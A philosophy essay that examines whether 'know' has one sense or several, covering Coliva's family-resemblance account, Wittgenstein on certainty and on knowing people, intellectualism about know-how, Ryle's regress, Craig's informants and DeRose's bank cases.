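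| Use | Example | What people ask for | What defeats the claim | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how without explanation | Knowing how to swim | Success in doing it | Repeated failure in ordinary conditions | Know-how with explanation, because both are abilities |
| Know-how with explanation | Knowing how to use a word | Correct use, and often an explanation of what the word means | Misuse, or explanations that do not fit the use | Know-that, because in both the speaker can support the claim in words |
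| Know-that on defeasible evidence | Knowing that there are 100 books on these shelves | Evidence, such as a count | New information that the claim is false or the count unreliable | The grammatical use, because both concern a proposition |
| "Grammatical" use | "I know that I am in pain" | Nothing further | No experience would count against it | Know-that on defeasible evidence |

Coliva does not say what defeats a claim to know-how, or how explaining a word is linked to giving evidence, but her examples suggest the answers in the table. The links form a chain like the one from tennis to dolls. Knowing how to swim and "I know that I am in pain" are at opposite ends of the chain and have little in common except that neither rests on evidence. Lucky guesses do not rest on evidence either, so the absence of evidence is no reason to call something knowledge.

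Coliva compares criteria to hooks. They guide people in using "know" in particular circumstances, but they are not necessary and sufficient conditions, and even in those circumstances they may not settle every case. She stresses that her account is preliminary. She thinks that defending a complete theory of knowledge as a family-resemblance concept would probably take a book, and says that a fuller list would have to include at least knowing who and knowing why.

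### "I know" in *On Certainty*

The grammatical use is the most disputed of the four. Coliva takes it from *On Certainty*, a selection from Wittgenstein's last notebooks in which he discusses the philosopher G. E. Moore. In 1939 Moore offered a proof that there is an external world, using premises such as "Here is a hand". He could not prove that he knew this, but he thought it absurd to suggest that he merely believed it. Wittgenstein replied that Moore does not know what he says he knows, although "it stands fast for him, as also for me".

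Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, explain this reply by describing knowledge as an achievement: people come to know things, and can then retrace their steps and give their grounds. But that Moore has a hand is at least as certain as any ground he has for believing it. On their reading, he is perfectly certain, but he is using "I know" for something that people take for granted whenever they investigate anything else. Wittgenstein compares such certainties to the hinges on which a door turns.

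Coliva gives two examples of the grammatical use. A person who says "I know that I am in pain" has no better evidence for knowing it than for being in pain, and the words "I know" only remind us that we treat people as authorities on their own sensations. The other example is "There are physical objects," which we must already take for granted for our experiences to support beliefs about particular objects. In cases like this, she says, we could replace "I know" with "it is certain" without loss.

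Interpreters disagree about whether this kind of certainty is a form of knowledge. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard agree that it is not, but they disagree about whether it is certainty about propositions.

*Austin and Wittgenstein on "Doubt" and "Knowledge"* discusses passages where Wittgenstein accepts the words "I know". A man looks at a tree he has seen all his life and says he knows it is a tree. According to Wittgenstein, the man was right to say this in the circumstances, even though the thing could conceivably turn out not to be a tree. It would be wrong to correct him by saying that he only believed it. Human fallibility alone is no reason to doubt a particular claim. We can imagine someone who wonders, each time he opens his front door, whether there is an abyss behind it, but this gives us no reason to wonder too.

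The two sets of passages are consistent if the man's claim about the tree is ordinary knowledge and Moore's claim about his hand is not. But it is hard to say how a familiar tree in plain view differs from a hand in plain view, so the distinction between know-that and the grammatical use is unclear in the cases where Coliva needs it.

The essay also makes the stronger and less convincing claim that if we discovered tomorrow that water does not boil at 100°C at sea level, we would be revising our earlier knowledge, not finding that we had been mistaken. Coliva cites *On Certainty* for the opposite view, that new information can show that someone did not know after all. This view fits better with how people take back claims to know.

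If Moore's "I know" expresses only certainty, the grammatical use is a use of the word "know" but not a case of knowledge, so it doesn't belong to the family. Coliva replies that the remaining uses would still be enough for a family-resemblance account. Her chain does hold without the grammatical use, since know-how with explanation still connects swimming with counting books.

### Truetemp and the chicken-sexer

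Coliva uses her distinctions to explain why philosophers disagree about certain examples. In one, from Keith Lehrer, a surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Mr Truetemp that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He has no idea why he has these beliefs and has never checked them. The question is whether he knows how warm the room is. Much the same question arises about the chicken-sexer, who accurately sorts chicks by sex without being able to say how.

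According to Coliva, the answer depends on which cases people start from. Those who think first of mathematics, where a person must have a proof to know something, will deny that either of them knows. Those who think first of someone correctly recognising the things around her will say that both know. Each side then treats its verdict as a counterexample to the other's theory, although it has only applied the criteria for one use of "know" to another.

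She finds the same mistake elsewhere. Philosophers who expect skilled speakers to have grasped propositions about grammar end up crediting them with unconscious knowledge of very complex rules. As she describes them, Descartes's followers expect knowledge of our own pains to rest on evidence, as our knowledge does when we count books, and also to be beyond doubt. They therefore suppose that we observe our sensations with an inner eye that never errs.

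The diagnosis explains why both answers about Truetemp can seem natural, but not which of them, if either, is correct. This is partly because the four uses do not cover his case. He has know-how without explanation, because he can tell the temperature. But the dispute is about whether he knows *that* it is 20 degrees, and by Coliva's criteria for know-that he should be able to produce evidence, which he can't. She thinks we often grant know-that for reliability alone and could appeal to that here, but then she needs either a fifth use or looser criteria for know-that. Without one of these, saying that he knows in one use but not in another only restates the disagreement.

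The fake barns are even harder for Coliva's diagnosis. Henry, who looks at the one real barn in a county full of fakes, can give the fact that he sees a barn as evidence for his belief. If he doesn't know, it is because of the fakes around him, not because he lacks an explanation. Coliva suggests that people who deny him knowledge may be demanding a conclusive reason, but her own list requires only defeasible evidence for know-that. If Henry learned about the fakes, that would defeat his evidence in the ordinary way, and nobody would need to borrow a criterion from another use of "know".

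Wittgenstein's remarks suggest another explanation of the disagreement about Truetemp. In section 141 he observes that we accept two kinds of criteria for saying that someone has in mind a certain way of using a picture, namely what comes before the person's mind and what the person goes on to do. The two usually agree but can conflict. He adds that the more abnormal a case is, the more doubtful it becomes what we should say. People who reliably tell the temperature usually have some idea how they do it, such as by feeling the heat or looking at a thermometer. Truetemp is reliable but has no idea how he does it, so only one of the two usual grounds for saying that he knows is present.

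On this explanation, the two kinds of ground belong to a single use of "know", and neither side has confused one use with another. If the disagreement came from mixing up two uses, as Coliva's diagnosis has it, people should become confident once someone made clear which use was in question, whereas many should go on hesitating if Truetemp is an abnormal case.

### What decides which criteria apply

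Coliva again appeals in general terms to our needs and purposes. Those terms were too vague to separate games from war, but with reading we can state the purpose before giving the verdict. A teacher wants to know whether a child will be able to cope with a new page. A child who has learnt the old page by heart may not be able to, so it makes sense for the teacher to ask how he got the words right.

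We can try the same with the chicken-sexer. A hatchery manager needs her to sort the chicks correctly and has no reason to care how she does it. A biologist who wants to teach the method needs to know which features of the chicks she responds to. In each case we can tell in advance from the purpose which ground will matter.

Such examples alone do not show that "know" works by family resemblance. Someone who thinks that the word has one sense with shifting standards can accept them and say that the biologist has set a higher standard than the manager. Coliva has a reasonable answer, which is that the biologist is asking for a different kind of thing. However accurately the chicken-sexer sorted, her accuracy would not tell him what features she was using. But this answer assumes that the biologist needs to learn this before he will say that she *knows* which chicks are male. He may grant that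 she knows and also want an explanation.

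## Knowing a person's character and knowing a physical law

Coliva's four uses of "I know" do not include knowing what someone is like. Wittgenstein discusses this kind of knowledge near the end of Part II of the *Philosophical Investigations*, which the fourth edition calls *Philosophy of Psychology*. He calls it *Menschenkenntnis*, the knowledge of people that a good judge of character has.

Readers often take these remarks to show how knowing people differs from scientific knowledge. A physical law is a useful test of that idea because people can state it briefly and exactly. Comparing a person's character with a physical law develops Wittgenstein's remarks, but the comparison does not appear in them. He mostly compares judgements about people with calculations and judgements of colour.

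### Better and worse judges

In section 355 Wittgenstein asks whether anyone can be an expert on whether people's expressions of feeling are genuine. He answers that some people judge better than others, and that those who know people better will generally make more accurate predictions. Some people can learn this through experience, not by taking a course. A teacher can help by occasionally giving "the right tip". The learner acquires correct judgements, not a technique. There are rules, but they do not form a system, and unlike the rules of calculation, they help only experienced people.

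Sorgiovanni (2020), in *Wittgenstein on the Constitutive Uncertainty of the Mental*, suggests some rules of this kind, such as that a rushed apology typically does not express real remorse. But a man may rush his apology because he is nervous or in a hurry. If we wrote these exceptions into the rule, we would think of another case that it did not cover. On Sorgiovanni's reading, Wittgenstein would also deny that the exceptions are due to our ignorance of complicated mental processes, an ignorance that a complete psychology might remove. This is harder to accept, since nobody can say in advance how much a better psychology would explain.

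Wittgenstein says that the evidence for such judgements includes "imponderable" evidence, like subtleties of glance, gesture and tone. *Music as Knowledge of Human Beings* (Guter, 2023) quotes the commentator ter Hark, who defines imponderable evidence as evidence that can make us certain of someone's state of mind although we cannot specify what in their behaviour convinces us. An earlier remark by Wittgenstein in *Philosophy of Psychology* helps to explain how this is possible. If we turn a drawing of a face upside down, we may see that the face is smiling but not exactly how, even though the drawing may be a very exact likeness. Someone could presumably measure every line in it without recognising the expression.

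Wittgenstein comes closest to a comparison with physical science when he imagines someone having imponderable evidence (*unwägbar*, literally "unweighable") about the chemical structure of a substance. He says such evidence would still have to prove itself through consequences that people can weigh. He describes the consequences of recognising a genuine feeling as more diffuse, but he still holds judgements about people to some test, since he expects good judges to make better predictions.

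Wittgenstein also observes that disputes about the result of a calculation are rare and short, and that people with normal sight generally agree about colours. But one person may be sure that a man is not pretending about his feelings while another doubts it, and neither need have reasoned badly or overlooked anything. Wittgenstein thinks he can still be as certain of another person's feelings as of any fact, but he cannot prove it in the way he could prove that 25 × 25 = 625.

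### A spring and a brother

Suppose a student knows Hooke's law, *F* = *kx*, where *F* is the force with which a spring pulls back, *x* is how far it is stretched, and *k* measures its stiffness. If *k* is 200 newtons per metre and the student stretches the spring by 0.05 metres, it pulls back with a force of 200 × 0.05 = 10 newtons. He also knows that the law fails if he stretches the spring too far. Its pull is then no longer proportional to the stretch, and eventually the spring will not return to its original length.

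A woman knows how her brother takes criticism. At a family dinner, their father remarks that the brother's new business is losing money. The brother laughs and says "Fair enough", and a friend thinks he has taken it well. His sister can hear from the laugh that he is hurt. She expects him to say little for the rest of the evening and to ring her within a day or two to complain. She can say that he takes criticism better in private and that he is usually offended when he agrees very quickly. But he also agrees quickly when he is tired, and she cannot say how she tells the difference.

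| | The student and Hooke's law | The sister and her brother |
|---|---|---|
| Learning it | Lessons, a textbook and a few hours with springs and weights | Years of living with him |
| Stating it | One equation and its limits | Some rough rules and a lot of stories |
| Checking it | Calculations, and readings on a spring balance | How well she reads him over many occasions |
| Teaching it | Exercises with correct answers | Tips, such as "Listen to how he laughs" |
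| Sharing it | Anyone who can multiply can use the equation and the value of *k* | A newcomer has to spend time with him before her tips are much use |

They also correct their mistakes differently. Suppose the student stretches the spring by 0.10 metres and predicts a force of 20 newtons, but the balance reads 17. He can check his arithmetic, the balance and his measurement of the spring's length. If these are in order, he can take more readings with the spring stretched less and plot them. If the points lie on a straight line up to 0.08 metres and then fall below it, he has learnt where the law stops applying to this spring.

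If the brother chats happily all evening and never rings, his sister may have misheard the laugh. Or he may have been hurt and hidden it, or he may care less about criticism than he used to. He might also have chatted happily because he knew what she expected. She can ask him, which the student cannot do with a spring, and his answer will carry some weight, though he may be too proud to admit he was hurt. She has no standard procedure for deciding between these explanations. Still, if she is wrong about him often enough, she and others should conclude that she does not know him as well as she thought.

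Some of the contrast comes from the choice of examples, because Hooke's law is about springs in general and her brother is one person. (Section 355 is about judging people in general, and someone who knows her brother well may be a poor judge of strangers.) It might be fairer to compare her knowledge of him with the student's knowledge of this particular spring. But a stranger who read the spring's stiffness and limit on a label could predict its pull as well as the student can, whereas no label she could write would let a stranger predict her brother as well as she does.

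### What a correct prediction shows

If the balance reads 10 newtons, the student's prediction was correct, and anyone who can read the scale can confirm it. One correct answer does not show that he knows the law, because he might have copied it. A teacher would therefore change the numbers and ask him again.

A single correct prediction by the sister shows even less, because "He will go quiet" is vague and plenty of people go quiet after criticism. To show that she knows *him*, she has to predict his reactions more accurately over time than someone who knows only how people usually react. Wittgenstein likewise says only that good judges' predictions will be more accurate in general.

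Guter argues that exact prediction conflicts with what we normally regard as human expression. He cites Wittgenstein, who writes that if he knew exactly how a man would grimace and move, there would be no facial expression and no gesture. But Wittgenstein immediately asks whether this is true, since he can listen repeatedly to a piece of music he knows by heart and its gestures are still gestures for him. This counts against the view that expression must be unpredictable. Even if the sister could foresee all her brother's reactions, his laugh would still express hurt.

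A passage in Wittgenstein's *Last Writings on the Philosophy of Psychology* gives a better reason for thinking that prediction is not enough. The passage, which Sandis (2015) discusses in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, describes a man who gets angry when we see no reason for it and is unmoved by things that excite us. Wittgenstein suggests that with experience we might come to foresee the man's reactions and "still not be able to follow him". A colleague who kept a record of the brother's sulks might predict the next one as accurately as his sister does, and still be baffled that a grown man minds so much.

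The colleague may know how the brother takes criticism without understanding him. Sandis quotes a similar distinction from Elizabeth Anscombe, Wittgenstein's friend and translator, who supposed she knew Wittgenstein well but was very sure she did not understand him. The passage from the *Last Writings* therefore shows that being able to predict what someone will do is not enough for understanding him, but leaves open whether it is enough for knowing what he will do.

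Physics has a similar gap. A student may calculate every force correctly and have no idea why springs obey Hooke's law. He lacks an account of causes, such as how the atoms in the metal resist being pulled apart. The colleague, by contrast, might begin to understand the brother if he learnt that the father had lent the brother the money for the business and had predicted that it would fail. Coliva separates these two kinds of understanding. She connects scientific understanding with knowledge of causes, and understanding another person's mind with an ability to put oneself in that person's place.

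In a 1949 letter to the economist Piero Sraffa, Wittgenstein wrote that some people find it almost impossible to understand each other because their whole lives are so different. Sandis infers that what the sister can say about her brother will not by itself enable others to understand him, because they also need to have enough in common with him.

### Skill, perception or understanding

Commentators disagree about what kind of knowledge *Menschenkenntnis* is. Guter classifies it as know-how, a trained sensitivity to people's expressions, and compares it with musicianship. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a score is marked at 88 beats a minute, but musicians nowadays have to play it at 94 for it to sound right. They can't learn this by setting a metronome, so they have to play the piece and listen. The sister's ear for her brother's laugh is similar, since she has no measurement that would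 replace listening to him.

Guter also claims that once people get such a judgement right, there is no room for doubt or for ordinary factual knowledge. This goes too far, since the friend at dinner was confident too, and he was wrong. In *Immediacy and Experience in Wittgenstein's Notion of "Imponderable Evidence"*, Boncompagni (2018) says more plausibly that such evidence gives us an immediate but fallible understanding of others. Wittgenstein could hardly distinguish better judges from worse ones if their judgements could not be mistaken.

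On Sorgiovanni's reading, an experienced judge often sees what another person feels rather than inferring it from rules. He compares this with how an art critic learns to recognise a painter's work. She may start with rules of thumb about brushwork or colour. She learns when to trust those rules by comparing many paintings by the artist with paintings by others, and eventually she can identify the artist's work by looking at it. This explains how experience could improve the sister's judgement without giving her a better rule.

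Sorgiovanni also tries to explain Wittgenstein's statement that our uncertainty about other minds is "constitutional" and "not a shortcoming". In one of his examples, a man says he is in pain, and one observer believes him while another thinks he is exaggerating. Sorgiovanni holds that the rules of evidence might not settle the matter even if the observers had all possible evidence. There may still be a fact to know, because someone who knew the man well might see at once that he was exaggerating. In other cases there may be no fact. If a patient groans under anaesthetic, it may be neither true nor false that he is in pain.

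The example of the exaggerated pain has a difficulty. The person who knows the man well presumably notices something in his face or voice, and Wittgenstein counts such things as evidence. If so, the evidence settles the question for someone who can read it, and only the rules are inadequate. The weaker claim that the rules are inadequate is enough for the comparison with Hooke's law. The sister and the friend heard the same laugh, but no rule she could give him would have let him hear what she heard in it.

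Sandis warns against concluding that understanding a person must be know-how because nobody can fully state it as a set of propositions. He says it is often a matter of knowing who, what or why. He is writing about understanding people and Guter about knowing them, so they may not contradict each other. Guter's reading and Sorgiovanni's are also easier to reconcile than they look. The sister's skill at hearing when her brother is hurt is know-how. By using it, she comes to know that he is hurt tonight, a fact she knows in the ordinary way, as she knows that the train has left.

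### Two objections to the contrast

A monist can use this last point to argue that the student and the sister both know a truth and differ only in their evidence. The student knows from measurements that the spring's pull is proportional to its stretch, and the sister knows from the sound of a laugh that her brother is hurt.

One reply is that the sister knows more about her brother than she can put into sentences. The monist can answer that some sentences rely on pointing at something. Sorgiovanni notes that a rule of evidence can have the form "*This* is evidence of toothache", said while pointing to the behaviour. In the same way, the sister might nudge the friend when her brother laughs and whisper, "That's how he sounds when he's hurt." She would then have stated what she knows, even though she could not describe the sound.

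This answer is good but incomplete, because the friend now knows the same truth about that laugh and may still fail to recognise the next one. Like the swimming instructor's beginner, he knows a truth but lacks the skill. The monist therefore has to explain what the sister has and the friend lacks, which is the familiar problem of reducing know-how to know-that. The example of the brother does not make that problem any easier or harder.

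A student of science will object that physicists need judgement too. The equation *F* = *kx* contains no instructions for deciding whether a particular spring is still within its limits, whether its own weight matters, or whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the balance. A textbook can add rules for these decisions, but applying those rules takes judgement too. Students learn much of this in the laboratory from other people's tips, and an experienced technician may suspect a bad reading before she can say what is wrong with it. Coliva's account supports the objection, since she counts being able to apply a theory as one way of understanding it and says that this ability is at least partly know-how.

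The objection is right that the contrast is not between rules and judgement, since physicists and the sister use both. But the technician can usually confirm her suspicion by a method that does not depend on her experience. She can swap the balance for another, and a newcomer who follows the procedure will get the same result. If two students disagree about the pull of a spring, they can measure it, and anyone who still disagrees after careful measurements has probably misunderstood something. The sister and the friend may still disagree about the laugh even after the brother tells them he was fine.

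People agree less about a person's character than about a physical law, but the difference is one of degree. Physicists at the edge of research may disagree for years about whether an effect is real. Some behaviour is also easy to read, and nobody needs the sister to interpret it when her brother storms out of the room. Wittgenstein contrasted judgements about people with sums and colours, where agreement is much closer than in a new area of physics.

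Another difference is that being able to state the knowledge matters more for the physical law, though applying it matters in both cases. A student who could not express the law in any form, whether words, symbols or a graph, would not normally count as knowing it, even if he had a good feel for springs. But people would still say that the sister knew how her brother takes criticism even if she could not state any rule about him.

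## Arguments that "know" has a single sense

A philosopher who thinks "know" has one sense can grant that people use different tests for whether a student knows Hooke's law and whether a sister knows her brother. But the philosopher has to show that the word means the same thing in both cases. Some arguments for this come from linguistics. Others appeal to how people benefit from knowledge, or to the way speakers seem to raise and lower their standards for saying "I know".

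### Tests for ambiguity

Linguists have ways to tell whether a word has separate meanings. "Ann is at a bank and so is Bob" can mean that both are at a financial institution or that both are beside a river. Except as a joke, it can't mean that Ann is at one and Bob is at the other. But "Ann has an aunt and so does Bob" can be true if Ann's aunt is her mother's sister and Bob's is his father's. "Aunt" therefore has one meaning that covers both relatives, although Latin had a different word for each.

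A related test applies one occurrence of a word to two phrases. "He took his hat and his leave" is a joke because "took" has to change its meaning halfway through. "She knows that it is late and how to get home" is ordinary, which suggests that "knows" keeps the same meaning throughout.

This example is too easy, however, because someone who knows how to get home knows a route, and that looks like knowing some facts. In *Knowing How, Savoir Faire, and Wissen Wie*, Wolfgang Schwarz turns to an example by the philosopher Ian Rumfitt that involves a bodily skill. John knows both how to twitch his ears and that his mother can't stand such tricks. The sentence sounds a little strained, but perhaps only because it is silly. "She knows how to swim and that the tide is going out" sounds better. Schwarz adds that he has seen no convincing argument that an ambiguity must always show up in tests like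 these.

His caution is reasonable. "The book is heavy and badly argued" sounds fine, although the physical object is heavy and the text is badly argued. So if "know" passes the test, it is probably not ambiguous in the way "bank" is, but it may still be polysemous. Passing the test also doesn't count against family resemblance, because the word expresses a single concept on that view too. For example, "Tennis and solitaire are both games" sounds as natural as "Four and nine are both square numbers".

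The case for a single sense is weaker for knowledge of persons. "She knows her brother and that the train has left" sounds wrong, and grammar is not the whole reason, since "She knows his address and that he has moved" has the same structure and sounds better. Jason Stanley, a leading defender of a single account of knowing facts and having skills, accepts a division here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowledge-how, he thinks "discovered" stands for one relation in "Jamaal discovered a new element" and another in "Jamaal discovered who left yesterday". He notes that German marks the corresponding difference for "know" with *kennen* and *wissen*. So even if Stanley is right about facts and skills, "know" may have a separate sense when its object is a person.

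### Knowing how as knowing an answer

Stanley and Timothy Williamson's 2001 paper *Knowing How* makes the best-known case that know-how is a kind of know-that, or knowledge of facts. Philosophers call this view *intellectualism*.

1. "Marie knows how to play the piano" has the same structure as "Marie knows where to find an Italian newspaper". In each, "knows" comes before an embedded question.
2. Marie knows where to find an Italian newspaper if she knows a truth that answers the question, for example that the kiosk at the station sells them.
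3. So Marie knows how to play the piano if she knows a truth that answers the question "How can one play the piano?"

The question has to be about Marie herself, since she might know how people in general play without knowing how to play. It also has to concern how she *could* play rather than how she *should*. She needs to know only one answer, just as a cook needs only one recipe to know how to make pasta. So Marie knows how to play the piano if and only if she knows, of some way of playing, that it is a way for her to play.

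Ryle had already pointed to a difference between facts and skills that this analysis seems to miss. He held that people can partly know how to do something, and get better at it, but cannot partly know a fact. "Truths can be imparted," he wrote, "procedures can only be inculcated." Carlotta Pavese replies that people who can name some of the guests at a party partly know who came, and that this is surely knowledge of facts. They may likewise know part of the answer to "How does one play the piano?" and learn the rest gradually.

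John Bengson and Marc Moffett object to the first step. In "I ate what I was given for dinner", the words "what I was given for dinner" stand for food, not a question. Perhaps "how to play the piano" similarly stands for a way of playing, and a pianist knows that way much as she knows Paris. This would explain why know-how comes in degrees, since people can know Paris well or badly. But "She has always known how to swim and has never wondered how" sounds natural, and what people wonder about is a question. The swimming sentence therefore supports Stanley and Williamson on the grammar.

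Grammar may not settle the matter. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, denied that Stanley and Williamson had given any reason to take their proposal seriously, and he and several other critics think they gave language too much weight compared with the sciences of the mind. Defenders answer that a good theory should fit both the language and the science. That is fair, but it means the grammatical argument is one piece of evidence among several.

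### Evidence from other languages

In Hornsby and Stanley (2005), Stanley argues that there is no reason to suppose "know" has a special sense in "know how", because languages generally use the same word there as before other embedded questions, as in "know where". This is good evidence that "know" does not have unrelated meanings by accident, as "bank" does, but it is weaker evidence against polysemy, because a word can have the same related meanings in several languages. For example, English, French and German speakers all call the bottom of a mountain its foot.

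Rumfitt objected in 2003 that speakers of French and several other languages often leave out "how". *Marie sait nager* is literally "Marie knows to swim", and Italians say *Maria sa nuotare*. Stanley answered that these sentences contain an unspoken "how". Several linguists and philosophers have pointed out that this answer does not work for Russian. Russian speakers ascribe skills with the verb *umet'*, which never takes a question or a that-clause. They can also say, with their ordinary verb for knowing, that John knows how to play the piano, and then deny it with *umet'* without contradicting themselves. Some philosophers conclude that the English "knows how" is ambiguous between these two meanings.

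But the difference can be explained without treating "know" as ambiguous. John may know how *one* plays the piano without knowing how *he himself* could play it. "How to play the piano" can mean either, so on this explanation the difference lies in the question, not the verb. The encyclopedia's entry adds an argument from translation. If "knows how to swim" correctly translates a Russian sentence with *umet'*, the two sentences are true in the same circumstances. So if the English sentence is about knowing a truth, so is the Russian one, whatever its grammar. But this argument assumes that the English sentence has been analysed correctly, which the Russian evidence was supposed to test.

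### Ryle's regress

Ryle thought any attempt to reduce know-how to know-that would lead to a regress. Suppose that whenever a chess player moves intelligently, she first considers some truth about how to play. People can consider truths well or badly, since she might think of one that has nothing to do with her position. To consider the truth intelligently, she would first have to consider another truth about how to choose the right one, and before that another, so she would never move a piece.

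Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that people can act on a truth without considering it. Someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door shows that he knows the door opens that way, without putting this into words or thinking about it. On some readings, Ryle wanted to establish only this point.

Ryle's defenders can restate the regress without assuming that people consider a truth before using it. Perhaps to use a truth they know, people must always also know how to use it. If that know-how is knowledge of another truth, they need further know-how to use that truth, and so on. Stanley objects that this regress threatens Ryle's own view just as much. If people need know-how to use the truths they know, it is unclear why they don't need more know-how to use their know-how.

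Brian Weatherson revived the argument by pointing to performances that are intelligent but not intentional. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot while reversing acts intelligently, though she may not have decided to remember. If using the right knowledge at the right moment takes know-how, the regress starts again. Intellectualists can reply that an action may be evidence of know-how without know-how guiding it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age although its age does not guide them. The comparison fits the driver less well, because what she learnt about blind spots presumably does guide her glance.

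Ryle also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows from them. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. He accepts this as a further truth and still does not see that the conclusion follows. Telling him more such truths will not help, because he needs to draw the inference. Some intellectualists answer that a student who cannot draw it has not understood the word "if". If so, understanding a truth already involves being able to do something with it. Wittgenstein drew a similar lesson from his example of a pupil who continues a series.

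### Practical modes of presentation

The swimming instructor's beginner knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. She meets the condition in Stanley and Williamson's analysis so far, but she would drown. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that the knower has to think of the way under a *practical mode of presentation*, meaning in a manner suited to doing it.

Suppose a man sees in a mirror that someone's trousers are on fire, but does not realise that he is looking at himself. He knows that the trousers of the man in the mirror are on fire, but he reaches for water only once he thinks "*My* trousers are on fire". He is then thinking of the same man in a different way. Stanley and Williamson suggest that the swimmer and the beginner similarly think of the same way of swimming differently.

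Critics answer that we understand how "I" differs from "that man" but have no independent grasp of how a practical mode differs from an ordinary one. John Koethe worried that the notion of a practical mode presupposes know-how, which would make the analysis circular. Coliva likewise regards practical modes as a restatement of the old distinction between theory and practice.

Stanley later tried to do without practical modes of presentation by looking more closely at "could". When the instructor tells the beginner that she could swim that way, he means that she could do so after training. To know how to swim now, she would have to know of some way that she could swim like that in her present physical state. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that practical modes cannot solve the problem of what the beginner lacks, and he also gives an example against Stanley's alternative.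 Mary, a good swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is as capable as before. Someone shows her a recording of herself in the pool the day before and tells her that this is how she can swim in her present state. She now has the knowledge that Stanley's account requires, but she would still drown if she tried to swim.

Pavese tries to clarify practical modes by comparing them with computer programs. A program breaks a task into operations the system can already carry out. On her view, the swimmer represents swimming through instructions she can follow for kicking, reaching and breathing, whereas the beginner represents it only as what that person over there is doing. So anyone who represents a task practically has the ability to perform it.

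This account makes sense of what the beginner lacks, but it does so by making ability part of know-how, as Ryle's followers wanted. They may still object that the instructions need not amount to *knowledge of a truth*. Some philosophers who study skill argue that the brain controls movement using representations that contain no concepts, and Pavese has since added such representations to her account. Even if she is right, intellectualism gives facts and skills a common definition but not common criteria, because people still tell whether someone knows how to swim by watching them in the water.

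Ability alone is not enough for know-how either. In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She can annoy him whenever she tries, yet she does not know how to annoy him. A natural explanation is that she is wrong about what annoys him. Intellectualists can explain this easily, since there is nothing Susie knows to be a way to annoy Joe. Philosophers who identify know-how with ability have to add that knowing how to annoy him requires being able to do so *intentionally*, and then say what acting intentionally involves.

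### Information and informants

On Robert Stalnaker's general account, to know something is to possess information and to be able to use it to guide what one does. Knowing that the train has left is then partly practical from the start, because someone who knows it will stop running for the platform or look up the next train. Stalnaker therefore rejects the picture that makes the regress most tempting, in which truths sit unused in the mind until some skill applies them. Unlike intellectualists, who try to liken skills to knowledge of facts, he makes knowledge of facts look more like a skill. L. A. Paul has since drawn on his account in discussing language models.

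This account covers the student, who uses the information in *F* = *kx* to predict a force, and the sister, who uses what she knows of her brother to decide when to leave him alone. The swimmer is harder to fit in, unless we say that her body carries information about water and balance that she could never put into words.

It also matters what one must be able to use the information for. After watching the recording, Mary can use what she has learnt to describe her stroke or pick herself out in another film, but not to stay afloat. Whether she can use the information to guide action therefore depends on which actions we mean. If the relevant actions differ between facts and skills, Stalnaker's single formula still contains different criteria for "know".

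In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig starts from what the concept of knowledge is for. He imagines people who lack this concept but need true beliefs about their surroundings, such as whether there is a tiger nearby. A man up a tree may see the tiger when those on the ground can't, so they need to pick out good informants, people who are likely to be right on the matter and whom others can recognise as such. Craig suggests that our concept of knowledge grew out of this need. Because people recommend informants to one another without knowing what each inquirer will have at stake, they come to want informants who are reliable enough for almost anyone.

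Craig distinguishes an informant, who tells us things, from a mere source of information, such as a tree whose rings show its age. His approach also helps explain why philosophers took true belief and being right for good reasons as necessary conditions for knowledge, since a good informant normally meets both. But if the concept developed around typical informants, unusual cases such as Truetemp may meet our need for an informant in one respect and not in another.

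On this account the chicken-sexer is an excellent informant about chicks, and the sister is a good one about her brother. The account fits swimmers less well, because someone drowning wants a person who can swim, not one who can tell him about swimming, and a good swimmer may be a poor source of advice. We could broaden the account to say that "know" picks out people to *rely on*, but we also rely on a strong man to lift a piano, and his strength is not knowledge. A function wide enough to include the swimmer therefore also includes strength. Coliva raised the same difficulty for minimal cores.

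Finding a function that "know" serves in every case would not show that the word has a single set of conditions. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that we use "good" to commend things as different as strawberries and motor cars, although what makes a strawberry good has little to do with what makes a car good. He counted commending as part of the meaning of "good", so he thought the word had a constant meaning even though its criteria varied. Anyone who takes this view of "know" can say that it has one sense. But this claim is much weaker than the claim that one definition fits every case. A defender of family resemblance could accept the weaker claim, and even use it to show what we gain from having one word for several uses.

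### The bank cases

A single sense of "know" can also yield different verdicts if the *standard* for knowing varies. Keith DeRose introduced a pair of examples in 1992. A couple drive to their bank on a Friday to deposit some money and see long queues. The husband suggests coming back the next day, because the bank was open when he went there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, little depends on when they deposit the money, and he says that he knows the bank will be open. In the other, they will be in serious trouble if the money is not in their account by Monday, and his wife reminds him that banks sometimes change their hours. He now says that he doesn't know and had better check. His evidence is the same in both versions, and both remarks seem true.

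The table compares three explanations for the case where a stranger with nothing at stake is talking about the husband in the version where he has a lot to lose.

| View | What changes when the husband has a lot to lose | Can the stranger truly say "He knows"? |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | The standard that his own conversation sets for "know" | Yes, if the standard in the stranger's conversation is low |
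| Interest-relative invariantism | Whether he knows, because he has more at stake | No |
| Strict invariantism | Neither the standard nor, with the same belief and evidence, whether he knows | Yes, if he knows in the version with little at stake |

Contextualists such as DeRose hold that the conversation sets the standard for "know", as it does for "tall". This explains why both of the husband's remarks seem true. But it also means that his later "I don't know" does not take back his earlier "I know", just as saying that a boy is too short for the basketball team does not take back saying that he is tall for his age. People don't usually hear the husband that way. If his wife asked whether he had been wrong earlier, he would probably say yes, not that he had been using a lower standard.

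Interest-relative invariantists, including Stanley, avoid this result. On their view, the meaning of "know" does not shift from one conversation to another, but having more to lose can deprive someone of knowledge. The husband's two remarks can then be about the same thing, but the view also implies some strange statements, such as that he would know the bank was open on Saturday if only his cheque were smaller.

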